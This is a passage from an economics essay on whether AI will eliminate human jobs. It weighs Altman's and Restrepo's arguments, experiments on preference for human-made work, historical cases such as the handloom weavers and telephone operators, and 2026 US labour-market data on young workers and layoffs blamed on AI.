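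Restrepo's finding about total wages is the most fragile. He acknowledges that the argument fails if the economy also depends on some other limited resource, because workers in a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for it. AI companies can outbid farmers for land and households for electricity. He thinks the damage would be limited because he expects AI to help expand the supply of these resources. Korinek and Suh (2024) are more pessimistic in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. In their model, wages collapse if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be and machines learn to do all of them. Scarce resources that nobody can reproduce may make the fall worse. Wages can fall even before machines can do every task, if companies automate faster than they invest in new equipment and there are too many workers for the remaining jobs. But if there are always enough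 human tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise forever.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) is also pessimistic. It argues that wages rose to about 20 times what people need to survive because labour was the scarce input in the industrial age. If machines can do everything people do, labour is no longer scarce, and wages fall as machines accumulate.

Compute might also stop growing. Restrepo's argument requires only that there be a great deal more of it, but a lasting shortage of chips or electricity would keep AI expensive. The ceiling on wages would then stay high, and people could keep their jobs through comparative advantage.

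None of these objections concerns what customers want from a person. Restrepo considers the idea that a therapist's "human touch" can't be copied, but assumes that enough compute can make up for its absence. He asks whether anybody would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI knew them perfectly and matched the best in the world, or keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked warmth. He offers no evidence about how people would answer. If some customers want a human regardless of quality, no amount of compute can replicate the work, and the ceiling disappears. Altman's argument that people prefer people depends on there being many such customers.

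### What people pay for human work

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), a survey about creative work, 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for something made by a human than for something made by AI. But they didn't have to spend any money to say so, and they might not pay more in practice.

Experiments with labels are more convincing because researchers show people the same work and change only who they say made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many of these experiments. When researchers labelled a painting as AI-made, people liked it less and rated it as less beautiful, less profound and worth less. Labels had similar effects on opinions of music and belief in news headlines. They lowered opinions even among people who said they couldn't tell human and AI work apart. This seems to be partly because people value the effort behind a work and its connection to the person who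 made it.

This supports Altman, but it also shows a weakness in the protection he describes, because the preference depends on who people believe made the work. The full title of *Beauty Is Human* adds that when people love AI-generated art, "they think a human made it". Unless buyers can check, a seller who passes off AI work as human can therefore collect the extra money without paying a human.

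The preference may also vanish when people spend money on something they mainly want to use or enjoy. *Creative destruction* (2026) describes an experimental market for games, some designed by people and some by AI. Buyers who didn't know who had designed a game would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's. When the researchers made it very clear that no human had been involved, buyers would still pay 6.0 cents more, a difference between the groups small enough to be chance. The buyers also knew how much effort the human designers had put in, which usually makes people value a product more.

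The experiment could have missed a small preference for games designed by people. A larger preference would have clearly reduced the AI's advantage once buyers knew who had designed the games, and that didn't happen. Because the buyers were choosing what to pay, I would give this result more weight than the survey's for predicting what people will buy. But the experiment tested only cheap games, and people may feel differently about a portrait or a wedding singer.

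In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects the preference for people to reshape the whole economy. He argues that as machines take over producing ordinary goods, people will spend a growing share of their money on things whose value can't be separated from the person who provides them. He calls this the "relational sector" and compares the shift with the one that moved 40 per cent of American workers off farms. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said this would happen because "humans are naturally scarce", however many machines there are.

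Some of his evidence comes from art auctions. In Buteau's summary, Imas and Graelin Mandel found that exclusivity raised bids for human-made artworks by 44 per cent and for AI-made ones by less. People seem to value owning something that others can't have, and a human-made piece gives them more of that feeling. Buteau sensibly warns, in discussing Imas's related work on exclusivity, that an experiment of this kind does not establish a universal rule about prices.

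Imas's examples of relational work include teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. These fields employ far more people than fine art does, but the experiments on art and games provide little evidence about them. A patient may want a kind nurse but not care whether a person or an AI reads the scan. Nurses and teachers also spend much of their day on records and marking, which few patients or pupils would pay extra for a human to do.

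### How many jobs this could support

The number of jobs depends on the share of income that people spend on human company and human skill. Imagine an economy with 100 workers and a total income of $10 million a year, where machines do all other work. If people spend 20 per cent of that income on human services, and wages are the only cost of those services, $2 million goes to wages. That pays for 100 jobs at $20,000 a year, or 40 at $50,000.

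Suppose AI then makes the economy ten times as rich. If people still spend 20 per cent on human services, the same 100 workers can earn $200,000 each. If they spend only 2 per cent, because they already have all the lessons and massages they want, pay goes back to $20,000. Altman hopes for the first outcome. In Restrepo's terms, human service would then be a bottleneck that no amount of compute could remove, which his premise about AGI rules out. With such a bottleneck, labour would keep a steady share of income, as it does when machines can't do an essential physical task.

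The experiments measure what people will pay for one painting or game today, not how a much richer society would divide its spending, so they can't show which outcome is more likely. The outcome also depends on who has the money. If most income goes to a small number of people who own compute, demand for human service depends heavily on their tastes, and even a very rich person can use only so many tutors and cooks.

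The same preference for human work would help some trades more than others. A nurse can look after only a few patients at a time, so more spending on nursing means more nurses or better-paid ones. A singer can sell one recording to millions, so a strong preference for human music might make a few singers rich and leave the rest looking for other work.

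## Whether new work has always replaced lost work

Altman's remark that "we always find new and better things to do" implies that new work has always appeared, that it has been better than the old work, and that the people who lost the old work got the new work. Historical evidence strongly supports the first claim. The second is true in the long run but was false for decades at a time, and the third has often been false.

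### Where new jobs have come from

The US Census Bureau keeps an index that its clerks use to classify the jobs people write on their census forms. Each decade's edition lists about 35,000 job titles. When clerks keep finding a title that matches none of these, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compared successive editions up to 2018 and excluded additions that merely reworded an old title. It didn't count "software applications developer", for example, because the index already had "software developer". The titles it kept include airplane designer (added by 1950), mental-health counsellor (1970), and both wind-turbine technician and sommelier (2010).

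They estimate that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent among production workers.

The 60 per cent is approximate, because the Census Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each title. If 30 of an occupation's 100 titles were new, the researchers assumed that 30 per cent of its workers held them. Many new titles are also specialities within old trades, such as the electrician who installs solar panels. Because the figure is a share of people with jobs, it could be just as high in a country with mass unemployment. Even so, it is good evidence that many new kinds of work appear.

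The amount of work in an economy is not fixed, though people who doubt that new work has always replaced lost work often assume it is. Economists call this assumption the lump of labour fallacy. British cotton spinning is a counterexample. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and 300 by about 1795. If the amount of work had been fixed, more than 99 per cent of the spinners' labour would have become unnecessary. But yarn became so cheap that Britain made far more cloth, and all of it needed weaving. The number of handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806, and many former spinners joined the trade.

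It is a fallacy to assume that the amount of work is fixed, but that doesn't mean people will always have enough to do. The total can grow while machines do most of the additional work.

Autor and colleagues also studied which inventions lead to new work by comparing the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of each occupation. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers do, and as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produces, meaning that it could make the product better or more varied. A patent could count as both. A 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat counted as automation of laundry work, while a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation for beauty workers.

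New job titles tended to appear in occupations with many augmenting patents. Automating patents did not lead to new titles, and they reduced employment. To check that the patents were the cause, the researchers used only the variation in patenting that came from breakthroughs two decades earlier. They estimated that 10 per cent more exposure to augmentation raised an occupation's employment by about 0.36 per cent over a decade, while the same increase in exposure to automation lowered it by about 0.42 per cent.

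So the inventions that destroy jobs in an occupation are mostly different from the ones that create new jobs there. If inventors concentrated on automation, workers could lose jobs without gaining new ones. But the study compares occupations with one another, so it could miss jobs that automation creates elsewhere, for example by lowering prices and leaving customers with more to spend.

New work seems to have started doing less to make up for automation after 1980, long before ChatGPT. In the simpler estimates, which don't use the earlier breakthroughs, 10 per cent more exposure to automation reduced employment by 0.03 per cent a decade between 1940 and 1980, too little to distinguish from zero. After 1980 the loss was 0.20 per cent. Over the same periods, the gain from augmentation fell from 0.21 to 0.08 per cent. Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too new to settle whether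 automation has sped up.

### Whether the new work was better

In 1940, Americans in newly listed jobs earned about 6 per cent more than similar people in older jobs within the same occupation. The new work may have paid better because it needed rare skills, or it may have attracted people who were more able in ways the census doesn't record.

The quality of new work has depended more on education since 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, much new work was in factories and offices, at middling pay. Since then, most has been in well-paid professions, with a second group in low-paid services. Among graduates, new professional jobs made up for the whole decline in new middle-paid jobs. Among people who had not been to college, low-paid personal and health services made up for most of that decline, so for many of them the new work was not better.

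Altman usually takes a longer view, and over two centuries he is clearly right about pay. Wages and living standards in industrial countries are far higher than in 1800. But the improvement took a long time to reach British workers. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared the growth of output per worker with the growth of real wages, meaning wages after allowing for changes in prices:

| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wages, growth per year |
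|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

At these rates, output per worker grew by about a fifth between 1800 and 1830, while the average real wage did not grow. From 1780 to 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by 12 per cent. Allen named this pause in wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845, around the time the pause was ending. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose by 123 per cent, more than output per worker did.

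In Allen's explanation, the new technology needed a lot of capital, so people who owned capital could earn more from it. Profits rose from about 20 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners reinvested much of this money, and once Britain had built up enough capital, wages began to rise with output. Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen thinks these may have been incidental because his model reproduces the pause in wage growth without them, but that doesn't rule them out as causes.

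Some economic historians don't accept that there was a pause. Gregory Clark estimates that wages grew faster, and output more slowly, than Allen's figures suggest, which would make workers the main winners of the Industrial Revolution. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, real wages rose by 21 per cent between 1770 and 1833 in the series that Allen builds on, and by 40 per cent in Clark's. Even the higher figure is only about half a per cent a year, which a worker would hardly have noticed from one year to the next.

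Nicholas Crafts raises a different objection, that workers' share of national income changed little. He accepts that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy. Both can be true because workers don't mainly buy what they make. Suppose a mill worker's wage stays the same while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread doesn't change. Her employer now has to sell twice as much cloth to pay her, but she can buy no more bread. If Crafts is right, employers didn't take an unusually large part of the gains. But workers' living standards still lagged well behind what they produced, which is what matters for whether their work had become better.

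### The handloom weavers

These averages don't show what happened to the people whose work the machines took over. Handloom weavers did well from about 1780 to 1800 because cheap machine-spun yarn created so much work for them. Then mill owners began to install power looms. Britain had about 2,400 in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could produce up to 15 times as much cloth as a weaver working at home.

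Acemoglu and Johnson report that a handloom weaver's average weekly earnings fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, while pay in the cotton factories stayed at around 120 pence. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings would buy 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–1825, averaging across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Weavers had reportedly managed on four days' work a week in the good years, but by the 1830s they were working six days a week, for 14 to 16 hours a day.

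Their jobs did not disappear during this time. There were about 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820, more than in 1806, and still at least 200,000 in the early 1830s. The machines hurt the weavers' pay, so counting weavers would not have revealed a crisis.

Power looms can't have been the only reason handloom weavers' earnings fell. Those earnings had already more than halved by 1820, when factories employed only about 11,000 weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and so many people had taken it up that they were probably driving down one another's pay. But earnings kept falling as power looms spread.

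Some weavers stayed because they valued their independence and hated factory discipline, but most had few alternatives. Machines already did much of the spinning, the cotton factories were growing too slowly to take so many people, and no other industry nearby was booming. Acemoglu and Johnson think new kinds of work became important only with the railways in the 1830s, and widespread only after about 1850, when a weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been 64.

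Weavers also had little political power. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people, many of them angry about conditions in weaving, gathered in Manchester to demand political reform. The authorities broke up the meeting by force, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

David Ricardo, whose theory of trade is the source of the argument from comparative advantage, changed his mind about machines. In 1819 he told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book saying that his opinion had changed considerably, and he wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work that people did, "there would be no demand for labor". Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably persuaded him, though nobody has identified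 when. Other historians think he still expected higher productivity to help workers in the long run.

His earlier confidence had a reasonable basis. Workers had rioted against spinning machines in 1779, but the spinners who lost work soon found it in weaving. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond wrote that many economists concluded from this that new machines would always do as little harm. Altman's claim that new work "always" replaces lost work rests on the same kind of reasoning, which failed in the 1810s in the textile industry, where it had started.

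### The telephone operators

A later case, with much better data, is more favourable to Altman. In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next 20 years, AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, installed mechanical switches in exchanges serving more than half its national network, so callers could dial for themselves.

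Cities switched to dialling at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could compare what happened to women in cities that had switched and in cities that had not. Lawrence in Massachusetts switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. The study covered more than 2,800 small and medium-sized cities, of which 261 had switched by 1940. The researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to follow individual operators from one census to the next, even if the women had married and changed their names. They then compared each operator with working women of a similar age and family situation in her neighbourhood.

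The change was abrupt. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by between 50 and 80 per cent.

Ten years later, women who had been operators in those cities were worse off than operators elsewhere. Those over 25 when the researchers first observed them were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working. Women of all ages who still had jobs were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and on average their occupations paid about 5 per cent less. The pay comparisons use the typical pay for each occupation because the census did not ask about earnings until 1940, so they would not show whether a woman earned less than others in her new job.

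A small government survey from 1933 followed 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries, including shops, offices and factories. That leaves 27, about a third, in neither group. Many of the women who found work had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before, even though the telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find them jobs.

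The next generation did much better. Switching to dialling removed about 2 per cent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T hired almost all its operators. But women in this group who came of age after the switch were as likely to have a job as those who came of age before it. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, and more worked in restaurants. The researchers found no sign that young women's wages fell significantly, though the wage data are limited.

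This is good evidence that new work can replace lost work within a few years, but weaker evidence that the new work is better. In an earlier version of the study, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) estimated that the share of young women's employment in restaurant work grew by 0.83 percentage points and the share in secretarial work by 0.54. Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but waitresses generally earned less.

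The recovery also depended on whether local employers were hiring, and whether they would hire young women. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch. It also held up less well in manufacturing cities, where most employers wanted men.

### Whether the people who panicked were wrong

According to one account of his interview with The Indian Express, Altman said that people who panicked about jobs during the Industrial Revolution were "shockingly wrong". They were wrong if they feared that Britain would run out of work for good. But the weavers complained to Parliament mainly that their earnings were falling, which was true. Most of them had died or grown old before the prosperity that justified the machines arrived.

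The other account also makes a weaker claim, that people failed to foresee the new jobs. This fits the census evidence, since nobody in 1940 was planning for wind-turbine technicians. But it would not have helped a weaver in 1820 to know that his grandchildren would have jobs he couldn't imagine.

Later generations have generally found work, and over a long enough period it has been better paid. The people who lost the old work have often done badly for ten years or more. Some did well, such as the spinners who moved into weaving, but their good fortune lasted only a generation.

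### The comparison with horses

All of these cases involve people, who have so far always found other paid work. Some economists think horses are a better guide to what happens when a machine can do everything a worker is paid for. The Nobel prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief made this comparison in the early 1980s.

For most of the nineteenth century, new technology created more work for horses. Railways replaced them on long journeys, but the trains carried so many more goods and passengers that towns needed more horses to take them to and from the stations. Anyone judging by this record in 1900 could have said that horses always found new work. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over pulling and carrying, almost the only work employers wanted from horses. Once an engine could do the work for less than the price of a horse's feed and stabling, more demand for transport no longer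 meant more work for horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the early twentieth century and only about three million by 1960.

One of three common replies to this is that people can own property. Horses got nothing from the tractor, but a person who owns shares in an AI company, or in a fund that holds them, gains when AI does more work. This helps only people who own enough. The weavers owned little besides their looms, which lost their value as power looms spread.

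Another reply is that workers in today's democracies can elect governments that tax the owners of machines and pay everybody else. Horses could not demand a share of the gains, and neither could most weavers, which is one reason both did so badly. But Altman's claim was about finding things to do, and a country could support its citizens generously without having paid work for most of them.

The last reply is that people, unlike horses, buy things they want. It is the closest to Altman's own argument, and both depend on customers having money to spend and preferring to hire a person.

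The replies give good reasons to think that people need not share the fate of horses, but weaker reasons to think that they will keep finding paid work. A better reason to expect that they will is that people can do far more kinds of work than horses could. When machines took over weaving or switching calls, people could still do thousands of other tasks that machines couldn't. How long that remains true depends on what AI can learn.

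### Whether the pattern will continue

Spinners became weavers, and young women who might have been operators became typists, because machines couldn't yet do those jobs. If AI can also learn the new jobs, as Amodei expects, displaced workers will have fewer jobs to move into. The telephone study can't test this, because a mechanical switch could only connect calls.

The size of the change matters too. Operators held about 2 per cent of the jobs in one group of workers, and the rest of the economy could absorb the next generation. If AI took over much of accounting, programming and customer service within a few years, people leaving all three occupations would be competing with one another for work.

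Feigenbaum and Gross are more hopeful. They argue that few present-day technologies would affect so many people in one occupation, and that local operators lost their work more abruptly than most workers at risk today are likely to. They published this in February 2024, when AI could do much less, but their point about abruptness is still a useful answer to people who think speed alone will stop the economy from adjusting. When a city switched to dialling, most of its operators lost their jobs almost at once, and the next generation still found work.

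Those young women had some warning, though. Telephone companies had to plan each changeover, and newspapers reported the plans, so girls still at school could learn to type instead. The national change was also very slow. According to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), inventors developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T took nearly a century to automate its operators' work. If companies are as slow to adopt AI, as Altman and Kapoor and colleagues expect, people will have more time to prepare. But a chatbot needs no new exchange building, and a company can start using one without giving future workers years of notice.

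Britain's wage recovery after 1840 may be the hardest part of the record to repeat. In Allen's account, wages caught up because owners kept investing until the country had enough capital for its new technology. The added machines made each worker more productive, and employers paid more for labour. This happens only if the machines still need people to work with them. In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, more computing power raises output without making workers more productive, so investment on its own would not end the pause in wage growth.

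Workers' political power could still make a difference. MIT Stone Center's *What Can the Early Industrial Revolution Teach Us About Technology and Work* argues that workers are more likely to gain from AI if companies use it to create new tasks for them, but that even then they will need enough bargaining power to secure a share of the gains. British workers had gained some of that power by the end of the nineteenth century, when their wages were rising fastest. Employers needed their labour, so a strike could be very expensive. If AI could do the strikers' work, workers would have to rely much more on their votes.

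## What has happened to jobs so far

By late 2026 AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States, where the evidence is most detailed. Unemployment was 4.1 per cent in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). But employers were hiring few people as well as laying off few. In September they hired 5.4 million people (3.4 per cent of all jobs) and laid off 1.6 million (1 per cent), according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026).

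In a market like this, people with jobs are fairly safe, but people looking for their first job struggle to find one. Amodei had feared that AI's effects would begin this way, with employers leaving jobs unfilled before laying anyone off.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence that this is happening comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up. Software development and customer service are both highly exposed.

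Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11 per cent. In the other three groups it rose by about 10 per cent. If the exposed occupations had grown as fast as the others, they would have had about 110 young workers for every 100 they started with, but they had about 89, which is about 19 per cent fewer.

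The study is better known for an earlier figure, a 13 per cent relative decline, which the researchers published in August 2025 and soon raised to 16 per cent. Those numbers came from a statistical model that allowed for changes affecting a whole firm. By the simpler measure, the gap was already 15 per cent in July 2025, so it has widened by four points since then, not the six that a comparison with the 13 per cent figure would suggest. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the model-based estimate has become more sensitive to the details of the model since they improved their data. It still shows a relative decline, but it is weaker evidence than it seemed a year ago.

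Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent. Firms were hiring fewer young people, not pushing them out, since the rate at which young people left exposed jobs fell at least as much as in other jobs. Base pay hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

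To see whether AI was involved, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but did not fall in the same way where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This pattern is hard to explain without AI, but it is still a correlation, and the researchers say they have not measured AI's causal effect.

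### Other explanations for the gap

Interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation. The US central bank began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms that find borrowing expensive often stop hiring juniors first. To test this, the researchers compared young people's employment growth in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with that in the least exposed fifth. The gap is about 18 percentage points. It barely changed when they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it kept widening after rates peaked. However, their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs.

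The pandemic explains part of the decline since 2020, when exposed occupations did unusually well because people could do much of the work from home. Their advantage grew by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed that gain, and the other 17 took exposed occupations below where they had been in 2018 and 2019.

Remote work might also make firms reluctant to hire beginners, who are harder to train from a distance. In data from online profiles and job advertisements, the economists Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. In the ADP data, however, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15.

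Education is a more serious problem for the study. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap fell to 9 points. In a second sample it fell to 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Graduates may have struggled in recent years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the formal knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to find. Among occupations that employ few graduates, young people's jobs also declined in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, which gives some support to the second explanation.

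Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP records but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey, and the margin of error on the survey estimate includes zero. Part of the difference comes from recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. ADP's clients also tend to be large firms, which may have adopted AI sooner. The gap is probably real among the firms in the ADP sample, but 19 per cent may be too high for the country as a whole.

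### Surveys that find little change

The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, to track changes across the whole labour market. It looks at how quickly the mix of occupations is changing and how long people from jobs exposed to AI stay unemployed. According to Rogelberg, the lab found no significant shift between ChatGPT's release and March 2026. A later analysis, dated 14 October, also found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

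The household survey captures large changes across the economy well, but it is poor at showing what happens to small groups. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis with it, they found too few people of each age in each occupation to get a clear answer.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the same survey to study people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree. They looked at June, July and August 2026, when a new class enters the job market. Unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher in those months, so they compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers. They also compared these graduates with older graduates and with young people who had not been to college.

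Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise by either comparison. The official unemployment rate leaves out graduates who want a job but have not started looking, so they added them in. This raised the rate by nearly two points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026. The result is evidence against a disaster for the class of 2026, though a survey this small could miss a moderate rise. The rate also doesn't measure the quality of jobs, since a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and is now serving coffee counts as employed.

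Executives also mostly report no effect. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed business leaders in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia (nearly 6,000 of them, according to People Matters). About nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. Press reports give different percentages because the February version of the paper had "over 80%" and the March revision had more than 90%. The researchers relied on executives' own judgement and had no comparison group. A manager who left two posts empty for several reasons might not count that as an effect of AI.

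The answers are also getting old, since the researchers collected them between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. The same executives expected AI to cut their workforces over the next three years by an average of 0.7 per cent, or seven jobs in a firm of 1,000. Employees expected a rise of 0.5 per cent. About 60 per cent of firms expected no effect, while about 5 per cent expected to lose more than one job in twenty.

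### Estimates of the jobs lost

Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in April that AI had reduced national job growth by a net 16,000 or so jobs a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. They scored each occupation for how easily AI could replace its workers and how much it could help them, then compared employment growth across occupations. The 16,000 figure combines 25,000 jobs a month lost where AI replaces people with 9,000 gained where it helps them, as Fortune (2026) reported.

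Sixteen thousand is about 0.3 per cent of the people American employers hire in a month. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) adds that the true effect was probably smaller, because the method does not fully count data-centre construction or the extra spending that comes from higher productivity. The bank's estimate had fallen to about 11,000 a month by June. All these figures depend on the scores, and on the assumption that occupations with different scores would have grown at similar rates without AI.

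A much larger figure came in November from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American research and policy groups. They calculated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. According to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*, the number of these jobs has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million.

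The 1.5 million figure is the gap between the actual number of jobs and a trend line, not an estimate of jobs lost to AI. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of it. At Goldman's April rate, AI would take almost eight years to eliminate 1.5 million jobs, and ChatGPT has been available for four. If Goldman's estimate is even roughly right, most of the gap has other causes.

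### Why these findings are compatible

Brynjolfsson and colleagues are worried about a small group of workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in their sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. If exposed occupations had kept pace with the rest, the additional young workers would equal about 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample. A change of that size over three and a half years is easy to miss in the national mix of occupations. Total employment in the sample grew by 6 per cent over the same period, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 per cent.

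Young people kept out of one occupation can also go into another. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent. That is why Fairlie and Wu can find no jump in graduate unemployment even though exposed occupations are hiring fewer graduates. Similarly, the young women who became typists after their towns automated the telephone exchange would not have shown up in the statistics as unemployed.

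Slow adoption helps explain the executives' answers. The Census Bureau found that only a quarter of American workplaces used AI even in late 2026, about a year after the executives answered. If AI had small effects at a few large firms, nine in ten executives would still have no effect to report.

Interest rates make it hard to say how much of the slowdown AI caused. They might explain much of the general fall in hiring, and AI might explain some of the difference between young people in jobs exposed to AI and everyone else. The evidence is consistent with a real but narrow effect of AI, though it does not rule out a smaller effect, or a larger one later.

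### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Altman said in New Delhi that some companies were "AI washing", though he did not know how many. The most commonly cited figures on this come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs. It counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give.

| 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts employers blamed on AI | Share |
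|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The AI layoff figures for November and for the year come from 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. It puts the total since 2023 at 214,218. Goldman counted 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026.

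The monthly figures depend heavily on which large companies make announcements and how they explain them, so the 97 per cent fall between May and October and the near recovery that followed are unlikely to reflect equal changes in AI's ability to replace workers. The figures also cover planned cuts, some of them years away. According to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

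Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. When customers are spending less, a company can look modern to investors by blaming AI for its layoffs. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, told Fortune that companies use AI to explain weak results that have more to do with cautious consumers and geopolitical tension. Cuts that employers blamed on AI rose by 160 per cent in the first 11 months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while all announced cuts fell by 41 per cent. Employers may have been blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but the totals can't show whether private companies changed their explanations, because more than half of the overall fall came from the government, which had made huge cuts in 2025.

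The layoff counts also miss companies that freeze hiring or don't replace people who leave, which the ADP data suggest is the main way AI is affecting young workers. Some cuts don't fit either description. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles." Vembu described the same thing in India in August.

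Altman was right that AI washing exists, but nobody can put a reliable percentage on it from what employers say. Researchers would have to track what companies do after the layoffs. If a firm blames AI for cutting 500 customer-service jobs, the explanation is probably true if it keeps answering as many calls with AI, and probably false if it soon hires 400 people in a cheaper city or simply serves fewer customers. American employers lay off about 1.6 million people a month, and they blamed AI for fewer than one in a hundred of their layoffs in 2026.

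### Signs of new work

The most visible new work is in construction. Goldman estimates that employment in trades connected with data centres has risen by 319,000 above the normal trend since 2022, up from 212,000 in its June figures. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, rightly warns against comparing this figure with the bank's count of 208,000 layoffs, because the first is an estimate of growth above a trend and the second is a count of announcements that misses posts left unfilled. These trades were one of the few strong areas in November, when total American employment fell by 6,000, although forecasters had expected it to rise by 90,000.

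This is new demand for existing occupations, such as electrician and steelworker. There is little evidence yet on whether AI is creating the new kinds of work Altman promised. Autor and colleagues found new job titles using census lists, which appear once a decade and so can't yet show what has emerged since 2022. Counts of job advertisements are available sooner but are less reliable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs that they are less committed to filling.

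There are better signs that AI is making existing workers more valuable. In the ADP data, employment of people over 40 grew faster in occupations where users mostly treat Claude as an assistant. Goldman's 9,000 extra jobs a month are in similar occupations. The bank gives construction managers, judges and education workers as examples of people AI is more likely to help than to replace.

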